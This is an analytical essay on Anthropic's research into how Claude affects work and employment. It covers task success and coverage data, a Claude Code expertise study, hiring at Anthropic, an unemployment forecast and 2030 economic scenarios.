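The January data on success are more useful. Claude judged whether each conversation had achieved its purpose and estimated how much time it saved. College-level tasks went about 12 times faster with Claude, and high school-level tasks 9 times faster. Success fell only slightly with difficulty, from 70 percent for the simplest chats to 66 percent at college level, so the gains were still larger for harder work, as we would expect if AI's effects are "skill-biased".

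The length of the task mattered more, especially when no person was in the conversation. In API records, success fell from about 60 percent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45 percent for tasks of five hours or more, crossing 50 percent at 3.5 hours. In chats, success fell so slowly that the trend would reach 50 percent only at about 19 hours. This difference is the best evidence in the January report that human direction helps. Anthropic suggests that it arises because people in chats break long tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way.

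However, the comparison isn't like for like, because each API record is a single exchange, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, and people choose which tasks to bring to a chat and which to automate. The data also predate Claude Opus 4.5 and all later models.

One January result doesn't fit McCrory's description well. Anthropic estimated that the average task in the economy needs 13.2 years of education, while the average task people use Claude for needs 14.4. If AI took over those tasks, the work left for people would on the whole be less skilled. Technical writers, for example, would stop analyzing developments in their field but would still draw sketches. Property managers' remaining work would be more skilled, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations. Anthropic responds that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, so professionals may become more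 valuable as judges of its work. This would apply only while Claude's work still needs judging.

Anthropic also estimated that these time savings could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over ten years. The estimate fell to 1.2 points based on chats and 1.0 based on API records after allowing for failed tasks, and to 0.8 and 0.6 after also assuming that tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of 0.5. Even 0.6 points would be a substantial gain, but these figures are projected from time saved per task and don't show how many people firms would employ.

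### What it means that no occupation is fully covered

McCrory wrote in July that there is no occupation in O*NET for which Claude systematically handles every task, and The Harvard Crimson reports that he repeated the point in September. Anthropic's records support this, but "every task" is a very high standard.

O*NET lists about 23 tasks per occupation. If Claude handled three-quarters of all tasks in the economy, spread at random, the chance that it handled all 23 tasks in a given occupation would be 0.75 to the 23rd power, or about 0.13 percent. That is about one of the roughly 800 occupations O*NET describes. The tasks aren't actually spread at random, since occupations that involve a lot of writing are more likely to have many covered. Still, AI could be doing most of the work in the economy without fully covering any occupation, so the absence of fully covered occupations is weak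 evidence of how close any job is to disappearing.

Counting tasks also doesn't account for how long each one takes. In January Anthropic weighted each task by its time and success rate to calculate "effective AI coverage," the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully. Data entry workers had some of the highest coverage of any occupation, although people used Claude for only two of their nine tasks, because one of those two, reading documents and typing in what they contain, takes up most of the day. Microbiologists had half of their tasks covered, but their effective coverage was lower than that share would suggest because they spend so much time at laboratory equipment.

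Few people do every task listed for their occupation, as Anthropic noted in June when trying to explain why users reported more exposure than its records showed. A clerk who does only data entry could find her entire job covered even though seven of her occupation's tasks are not.

The records can also overstate coverage, because Claude may help with only part of a task, such as preparing a lecture that a teacher still has to give. McCrory's claim is therefore most convincing for occupations whose remaining tasks take up much of the day and require a person to be present.

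### Whether people learn to use Claude better

In the July essay, McCrory argued that if AI was "good enough on its own", experience with it wouldn't matter. His evidence came from the March 2026 report *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), which sampled a million conversations from one week in February. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users more often worked through a task with Claude in several rounds, which McCrory calls using it as a thought partner, and less often handed over the whole task. Their conversations were also 7 percentage points more likely to be about work.

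The much-quoted 10 percent higher success rate is a proportional difference. The absolute gap, with Claude again judging success, was about 5 percentage points. It shrank to 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was 4 points when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

These controls address the possibility that experienced users bring easier tasks, but not the possibility that less successful users quit. If half of 100 new users succeed in 70 percent of their conversations and the other half in 60 percent, the average is 65 percent. If 40 of the weaker half quit within six months, the average among those who remain rises to 68.3 percent, though nobody has learned anything. That increase is about the size of the gap Anthropic found. The earliest users may also have been more technical to begin with.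 Anthropic acknowledges both problems, and following the same people from their first week would mostly settle the question.

Even if people do learn to use Claude better, that only partly supports McCrory's inference. A manager may get better work from Claude after six months of practice and therefore need fewer assistants. A skill that people can learn in six months of ordinary use also won't command high pay for long, unless it builds on expertise that takes longer to acquire.

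### Planning and execution in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which McCrory co-wrote, studies expertise using about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs software on a user's instructions. The sessions came from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript, listed the important decisions and attributed each one to itself or the user. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

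Claude also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating is specific to the task, so an experienced programmer trying an unfamiliar language can count as a novice, and an accountant who can't program can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script must enforce. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice's.

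The next table compares outcomes for sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject. "Verified success" means Claude judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as software passing its tests or the user confirming the result.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
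| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The table supports McCrory's statement that people with more expertise succeed more often and recover better from Claude's errors. But most of the difference is between novices and people with a working knowledge of the subject. Deep mastery adds little beyond that, which fits poorly with the idea that AI rewards the most skilled.

People outside software occupations reached verified success in 29 percent of the sessions that produced code, compared with 34 percent for software workers. Managers did slightly better than software workers. Knowing what the software should do seems to help people use Claude Code, while knowing how to write it seems to be less of an advantage than it was. This augments the work of a finance department, but it might displace a programmer who used to write the department's scripts.

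Part of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session in which Claude keeps correcting the user is likely to go badly and to result in a low expertise rating, so the same events can affect both scores.

The 70 percent figure excludes sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The remaining sessions all involve a person, so people naturally make many of the decisions in them. The study also couldn't determine whether anyone used the resulting code.

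### What users expect for their own jobs

In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that Anthropic published in June, more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within 12 months. Only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own job in that time. Of those, 38 percent, or about 4 percent of all respondents, gave AI as a reason. Most people who expected AI to be able to do their tasks evidently didn't expect to lose their jobs as a result, which is consistent with McCrory's argument that a job is more than its tasks.

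Ten percent is slightly below the normal rate at which Americans lose jobs in a year, but it is not especially reassuring, because the respondents were mostly knowledge workers in stable employment, who would ordinarily face less risk. They were also far more pessimistic about others. More than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job within a year above 60 percent. That forecast may be too pessimistic, since people tend to think misfortune will strike someone else, but junior workers are also the group whose employment has fallen in the payroll records.

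The respondents who handed the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay, job security and prospects of finding a new job. Anthropic concedes that enthusiasts may simply delegate more. The result also makes sense if AI displaces other people, because the person who delegates usually keeps the benefit. In the same survey, 27 percent said AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy, which is money that people selling those services used to earn or might have earned.

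### The research assistant

Jason Furman, the economist who moderated McCrory's September appearance at Harvard, asked whether replacing Furman's research assistant with an AI model would be augmentation or displacement. McCrory said it would be both, because the model would augment Furman's work and displace the assistant. He called this the "uneven incidence" of AI's effects.

Axios and others reported in January that 52 percent of Claude chats in November 2025 counted as augmentation and 45 percent as automation. These labels describe how a user and Claude work together, not whether anyone lost work as a result. If a user refined a literature review with Claude over ten rounds, the chat would count as augmentation, even if the user had stopped paying an assistant to do it. If the user told Claude to translate a menu, the chat would count as automation, though nobody would have lost work.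 The share of augmentation could therefore rise while employment fell, and the record of a successful chat wouldn't show whether the user had decided not to hire someone.

The same difficulty affects McCrory's plan to steer the technology. At Harvard he said that his team wanted to "operationalize directed technical change", which means developing technology to complement workers instead of replacing them, though he added, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not." To steer towards augmentation, Anthropic would need to know what happens to the assistant as well as the professor, but its usage records cover only the professor. McCrory also wants to use economics to clarify Anthropic's trade-offs between public benefit and commercial interest, while leaving society to make choices that the company shouldn't make alone.

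### Anthropic's own workforce

An employer can observe both. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined the company's employment records with data on AI use, output, calendars and hiring decisions, along with staff surveys and 17 long interviews. McCrory and Massenkoff are two of the paper's four authors. Anthropic had studied its own workplace once before, in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), which surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and found that AI was radically changing their work. The October 2026 study covers hiring in much more depth.

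Juniors made up 27 percent of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 and 9 percent in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes this as AI cutting entry-level hiring, but a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer juniors. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that the company had tripled in size and was hiring more technical staff than before. If a technical department grew from 100 to 300 people while its junior share fell from 21 to 14 percent, it would go from 21 juniors to 42. If it hired three times as many people as before, it would hire as many juniors at 9 percent as it had at 27 percent.

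There are better reasons to think AI reduced the demand for junior staff. Advertisements for junior posts fell particularly sharply after December 2025. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a detailed summary from Tencent's technology news service. The number of junior staff also grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude in more complex ways.

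This part of the study conflicts most with McCrory's reluctance, in the July essay, to blame AI for weak hiring of young people. High interest rates and economic uncertainty are poor explanations at a company that is tripling in size. A maturing start-up might want more experienced people anyway, but that wouldn't explain why managers named AI as their reason.

Output per person rose at the same time. Engineers' commits reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Sales staff closed more deals, and the company processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. The adopters added much more code, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code people wrote. But employees chose when to adopt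 agents, so the most eager or the busiest may have adopted them first. Commit counts also overstate the gain in finished software, as they did among the GitHub developers.

By August 2026, agents working under employees' direction logged six hours for every hour the employees worked, and 19 in the research departments. That doesn't mean six times the output. One person can run several agents at once, and 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains that three agents working for an hour count as three hours.

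People couldn't keep up with the agents. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights an estimate of how long employees would need just to read what their agents write in a week. It is 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. At the reading speed Wilmers and colleagues assumed, 424 hours is more than six million words.

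So employees read selectively and spend more time on what the study calls meta-work, such as building tools to monitor agents and checking on their progress. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of working time. One engineer complained that agents raise trivial requests with the same urgency as serious ones. Another set up an agent to sort other agents' requests. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business, and a company could well produce more text than it can use.

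Human attention is the bottleneck at Anthropic, which uses AI about as heavily as any company. This supports the July essay well, because it is a weak link of the kind McCrory describes. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy, which also fits his claim that AI favors skilled workers. They put less weight on technical domain expertise, which seems to conflict with the Claude Code study unless "expertise" there mainly means understanding what needs doing. But employees are already trying to automate supervision, so the bottleneck may not last.

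### How far other firms resemble Anthropic

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. But Anthropic is an unusual employer, and its example could mislead in either direction. Its staff build Claude, so they probably know better than most how to use it, and much of their work is code and text, which Claude handles well. Hospitals and builders have far less such work. Most firms would therefore change more slowly, and perhaps never as much.

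Anthropic's growth could make AI's effects on employment look milder than they would be elsewhere. A company that can sell nearly everything it produces will use higher output per person to expand, whereas a firm with flat sales might cut staff. Growth also lets a company change its mix of staff without dismissing anyone, by keeping its current juniors and hiring at other levels.

According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted by the Guardian also questioned the study's motives and framing because Anthropic was expected to list its shares as early as November. Investors would like to hear that Claude multiplies output, and outsiders can't check the internal records. The decline in junior hiring is less flattering, and McCrory had more reason to play it down than to invent it, so it may be the more trustworthy finding.

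Other companies have begun to report something similar. For Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. According to the interviewees, layoffs were rare but firms were hiring less, and AI was often most useful where they had redesigned jobs around it. Interviews with one company's customers can't establish how common this is, but they make it less likely that the shift away from hiring is unique to a firm that develops AI.

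## The one-year forecast and the scenarios to 2030

In his July essay, McCrory did not expect unemployment to be "noticeably higher a year from now", or "at least not because of AI", as Lichtenberg quotes him. That forecast can be checked in the summer of 2027. Two months after the essay, he and four other economists published a model of what AI might do to the US economy by 2030. Unemployment hardly changes in one of its three scenarios and reaches almost 12 percent in another. The one-year forecast will probably prove correct, but that will be little evidence about later years, because the scenarios barely differ before 2028.

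### Scoring the forecast

Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, the latest figure McCrory had, so the natural test of his forecast is the rate for June 2027. So far the rate has moved in his favor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows that it stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 percent from March to October. In *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, Carbonaro (2026) reports that it was 4.0 percent (6.9 million people) in November, down from 4.5 percent (7.8 million) a year earlier.

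Because the forecast includes a condition about AI, the unemployment rate alone can't show whether it was right. McCrory could still be right if an ordinary recession pushed unemployment to 6 percent by June 2027. On a literal reading, he would also be right if AI put 500,000 people out of work while retirement and lower immigration removed as many job seekers from the labor force, because the rate would hardly change. But most readers want to know how AI affects unemployment, and in that case it would have made the rate about 0.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been.

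The second case is plausible because the labor force has been shrinking. Employers added an average of only 48,000 jobs a month in the year before October, yet unemployment fell. Rainey quotes one economist who called the November figures "awesomely strong", because most people who want a job have one, and another who called them "shockingly weak", because few industries were hiring.

The industry figures are also inconclusive. Professional and business services, which employ many exposed workers, had added 269,000 jobs since October 2025, and unemployment among people with at least a bachelor's degree was only 2.6 percent in October. But the information sector lost 33,000 jobs between August and October, and Carbonaro quotes an economist saying that insurance employment had fallen for 13 months in a row. McCrory's comparison of exposed and unexposed workers also leaves out new entrants to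 the labor force, who made up about 11 percent of unemployed people in October.

McCrory didn't say how large a rise would be noticeable. Half a percentage point seems a fair threshold, so a rate of up to 4.7 percent in June 2027 would make him right on the literal reading. If the rate is higher, the comparison between exposed and unexposed workers becomes important. A half-point national rise that fell entirely on the most exposed quarter of workers would raise their unemployment by 2 points, about twice the smallest change Massenkoff and McCrory said they could detect. An AI effect that reached all workers, for example through weaker consumer spending, would be much harder to tell from a recession. As Anthropic's March study pointed out, the pandemic raised unemployment so much and so suddenly that the effect was clear without sophisticated statistics, but a slower change would leave more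 room for other explanations.

### How the scenario model works

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62.4 percent of workers. In the paper's scenarios, AI directly affects only the tasks in these occupations, not those in other occupations such as construction, cooking and driving.

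The division is coarse, since the cognitive group includes teachers and nurses, whose work is partly physical. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, suggests that displaced coders might become electricians or nurses, but in the model only those who became electricians would leave the cognitive group.

In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI enters the economy one piece of work at a time. It augments some contract reviews, so a lawyer still does them but finishes sooner. It automates others, and the money that paid for the lawyer's time goes to the owners of the software and computers, even if the saving is small. The economy then produces more, which increases demand for the work of electricians and cooks. But tasks are assumed to complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so only half of the labor that augmentation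 saves goes into doing more of the same task. Demand for lawyers therefore doesn't grow enough to keep all of them busy.

For all cognitive workers to keep a job, their wages would then have to fall. Wages close only half the gap to that lower level each year. In the meantime, firms stop replacing people who quit, and lay people off if that isn't enough, much as Amodei and the Axios reporters had described. Displaced workers look for jobs in both groups, but their search is far less effective outside their own, and unemployment rises while they look.

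Each scenario consists of five numbers about AI and two about labor-market frictions, which delay workers' moves to new jobs. The table gives the numbers for 2030.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption: share of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on work done with AI, relative to without | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
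| Automated share of AI use | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Friction: effectiveness of searching outside one's own group, where 1 is no handicap | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Friction: share of missing staff that growing occupations advertise for each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The value of 0.17 comes from CPS data for 2010 to 2019, when about one in seven unemployed people who found a job changed groups. Korinek and colleagues assumed the lower values, reasoning that switching gets harder when many people try it at once. The last friction instead limits unemployment, because employers in the extreme scenario advertise jobs faster.

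All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Reach is 14 percent, the average of Anthropic's observed exposure measure across occupations, so the model shares that measure's dependence on Claude users. Adoption is 10 percent, a judgment based on a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. The economists based the productivity gain mainly on workplace trials, and their starting values are about a quarter, on a logarithmic scale, of Anthropic's earlier estimates from conversations with Claude.

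Two approximations explain most of the results. The first is for total factor productivity:

rise in productivity ≈ 0.6 × reach × adoption × gain

The gain is the natural logarithm of the productivity multiple in the table, and 0.6 is labor's share of income before AI. In the substantial scenario, the rise is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. The second approximation is for the labor share:

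fall in labor share ≈ 60 points × reach × adoption × automated share × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

This gives falls of 0.6, 4 and 16 points in the three scenarios, close to the full model's 0.6, 3.9 and 14.8. The gain in productivity doesn't appear in the second formula because automation takes the whole payment for a task away from workers, whether AI does the task slightly or far more cheaply.

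### The three scenarios

The table shows the results for January 2030. It compares GDP and wages with those in an economy without AI, and cognitive employment with its mid-2026 level.

| Outcome | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
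| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues treat 3.8 percent as the normal unemployment rate, slightly below the official rate in November 2026. The changes in unemployment in their scenarios, about 0.1, 0.8 and 8 percentage points, are therefore more useful than the levels.

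In the substantial scenario, the economy would change greatly with little effect on the unemployment rate. Growth would be faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom, and in about four years the labor share would fall almost as much as it did in the four decades after 1980. Unemployment would still be 4.6 percent, below the 5 percent that triggers the first level of measures in Anthropic's policy framework, so anyone relying on that trigger could miss the change entirely.

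In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers' share of income is a quarter smaller, so total labor income is almost unchanged. Capital owners receive the entire gain, and their income is 81 percent higher. Cognitive workers' combined pay is 31 percent lower. Compensating them fully would cost about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. The country could afford this because its gain is almost three times their loss, but Korinek and colleagues note that transfers on this scale in response to a new technology have no precedent.

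In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI, because pay rises so much outside cognitive work. Anthropic has also considered worse outcomes, citing research in a policy paper on scenarios in which output doubles but wages collapse.

The scenario reaches 11.9 percent unemployment, in the lower part of Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent, four months before his forecast period ends. In this model, unemployment reaches even the bottom of that range only if AI does 30 percent of all work by 2030, does nearly all of it without people, and creates no new tasks for them. None of the economists' published variations raises overall unemployment above 15.2 percent. But they leave out recessions, and a recession combined with weaker AI effects could also push the rate above 10 percent. The model can't test Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs, because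 all workers within a group have the same pay and skills.

### Why the scenarios look alike until 2028

McCrory can expect no noticeable rise by mid-2027 and still help write a scenario with 11.9 percent unemployment, because he and his co-authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they aren't predictions. The timing also makes the two compatible. Korinek and colleagues stress that almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Reach and adoption follow S-shaped curves, which start slowly and then steepen, and multiplying one by the other makes the late acceleration sharper. Their curves imply these shares of all work done with AI:

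| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| January 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

In the extreme scenario, AI would be doing 4.5 percent of work when McCrory's one-year forecast ends, slightly more than it would be doing in 2030 in the modest scenario. Unemployment might have begun to rise by the end of the forecast period, but the increase could easily be too small to attribute to AI. Adoption data should distinguish the scenarios sooner than unemployment data. By January 2028, AI's share of work in the extreme scenario is more than three times its share in the modest one.

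The September paper also interprets the calm labor market more cautiously than the July essay. In July, McCrory argued that AI was already big enough to affect the national figures, so the lack of a visible effect was informative. The paper's starting values imply that AI did 1.4 percent of the country's work in mid-2026 and had raised total factor productivity by about 0.3 percent. Effects that small would be nearly invisible in unemployment, whatever AI does later. Korinek and colleagues say that the muted effects so far could mean either that AI's impact will stay modest or that an extreme change is just beginning, and that nobody can yet rule out any of the three scenarios. They think the answer may become clearer within a year or two.

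The reasoning in a paper McCrory co-wrote implies that his finding is poor evidence that AI's future effects on the labor market will be benign, though it doesn't undermine what he found about the past.

### Changing one assumption

The speed at which cognitive wages adjust is one of the model's most uncertain assumptions. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, but pay for new hires changes quickly, and economists don't agree on a value for the two combined. The table shows the extreme scenario with only that assumption changed.

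| Share of the wage gap that closes in a year | Cognitive wages | Cognitive unemployment | Overall unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Half | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

AI's abilities and use are the same in every row. In the first row, almost all cognitive workers have jobs, but they earn a little over half of what they would without AI. In the last row, those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would without AI, but nearly a quarter of cognitive workers are looking for work.

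In the first row, unemployment would be lower than normal, both overall and among cognitive workers, while office pay collapsed. McCrory's main test would miss this harm, because unemployment is a good measure of the harm from AI only if wages are slow to fall. The row is an extreme case, since pay is unlikely to adjust immediately, but a reassuring unemployment test still needs a wage test beside it.

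The other sensitive assumption is how much the supply of capital grows when its owners can charge more. Automated work needs data centers and other equipment. If these are scarce, their owners can charge more and less is left for wages. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. If it grew by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent higher. They concede that five years of saving at historical rates would imply a lower figure than theirs, but argue that investors worldwide finance computing equipment and can build it in a year or two. Their argument is reasonable, but the higher figure raises the published wage estimates.

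Relative to the gains, a less capable AI can do workers more harm than a highly capable one. The economists combined the substantial scenario's values for reach, adoption and productivity with the extreme scenario's values for automation, new tasks and searching outside one's group, and assumed that capital was scarce. In this case, GDP was 7.2 percent higher, but labor income fell by 4.3 percent of GDP. Protecting cognitive workers' income would have taken 84 percent of the economy's gain.

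### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

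About a quarter of respondents said that AI could already build and maintain a software product. Fifty-two percent expected it to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then, while 40 percent said it would never make one. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. But the median answers implied that people would use it for only 40 percent of what it could do, that about half of that use would be automation, and that a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a new job.

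Running each respondent's answers through the model gives a median outcome close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher and unemployment at 4.6 percent. About 10 percent of respondents have views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic.

The economists calculated the 4.6 percent unemployment figure partly from Americans' survey answers. The survey didn't ask about unemployment, so the figure isn't the respondents' own forecast. It uses answers from only 3,259 people, because the researchers had randomly assigned some of the others to answer about 2027, and many were unsure about at least one question. For everything the survey didn't cover, such as how many new tasks AI creates, the economists used the substantial scenario's values, which pulls the results towards that scenario.

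The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When the survey asked employed people about their own jobs, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do tasks that fill 27 percent of their working hours by 2030. The same group's answers about the eight tasks implied 71 percent. Using the lower number would mean AI could do about 17 percent of all work, less than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, but they know those jobs better than they know contract law or bookkeeping.

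### What the model leaves out

Some omissions make the model's unemployment figures too low. The model ignores how layoffs reduce consumer spending, which leads to further layoffs. It also assumes no rapid progress in robotics. Better robots would raise output further, but they would compete with electricians and cooks, so displaced office workers would have fewer places to go and the 34 percent wage gain outside cognitive work would shrink. The robotics assumption is the main reason the economists stop at 2030.

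Other omissions instead lead the model to overstate unemployment. It excludes the extra demand from building data centers, which was already supporting some jobs in 2026. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. Displaced workers in the model also never stop looking for work, but in practice some would retire or return to education and no longer count as unemployed.

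Two of the model's simplifications hide harm to workers without clearly changing the unemployment rate. First, the model assumes that displaced workers who switch to the other group earn its full wage immediately. Studies of past layoffs find losses of 10 to 20 percent among people who find new work, concentrated among those who change occupation. Second, the model spreads new entrants to the labor force across the two groups and the unemployed in proportion to the size of each, so it can't reproduce the weak hiring of young people, the one effect McCrory acknowledged might already be visible.

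Anthropic sent a draft to outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and published a summary of the criticisms it had not yet resolved. Some reviewers questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink. They shrink in all three scenarios, partly because the scenarios assume that tasks complement each other. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were above 1, augmentation would attract workers to cognitive jobs and offset some of the losses from automation. Published estimates of this elasticity fall on both sides of 1.

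The reviewers also disagreed with one another about the range of scenarios. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others felt that the modest one understates what the data already show, a criticism that applies to McCrory's reading of the labor market as well as to the model.

### Recursive self-improvement

McCrory said in July that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build successively better AI systems, could lead to a very different outcome. Lichtenberg reports that if AI began to automate innovation itself, standard economic models would allow for something like a "singularity", in which growth keeps accelerating. Anthropic's guide says the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI.

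The model can't show how likely AI is to speed up its own improvement, because it doesn't represent that process. Research receives a fixed share of GDP, so AI helps it mainly by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, this raises the growth of useful ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. New ideas make workers more productive but don't make AI any better at automating their work. Korinek and colleagues say the gains from self-improvement are in effect "hard-coded" into the productivity numbers they chose for each scenario. They call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought it might be too low. With a feedback loop, growth would be faster and displacement would come earlier than in the model from the same starting point.

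Evidence from late 2026 shows that AI was speeding up parts of AI development, but not yet how much faster the models were improving as a result. Anthropic's engineers were producing several times as much code as in December 2025. But Wilmers and colleagues found that in interactive sessions, the engineers' agents spent most of the time waiting for a person, which suggests that human attention still limited the pace.

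Self-improving AI would not produce the extreme scenario without fast adoption. If AI became as capable as that scenario assumes but adoption reached only the modest scenario's 20 percent, AI would do 10 percent of all work in 2030, less than in the substantial scenario, and the labor share would fall by about 5 points instead of 15. To reach the extreme scenario, employers would have to go from using AI for a tenth of the work it can affect to six-tenths in three and a half years, while the amount of such work more than tripled.
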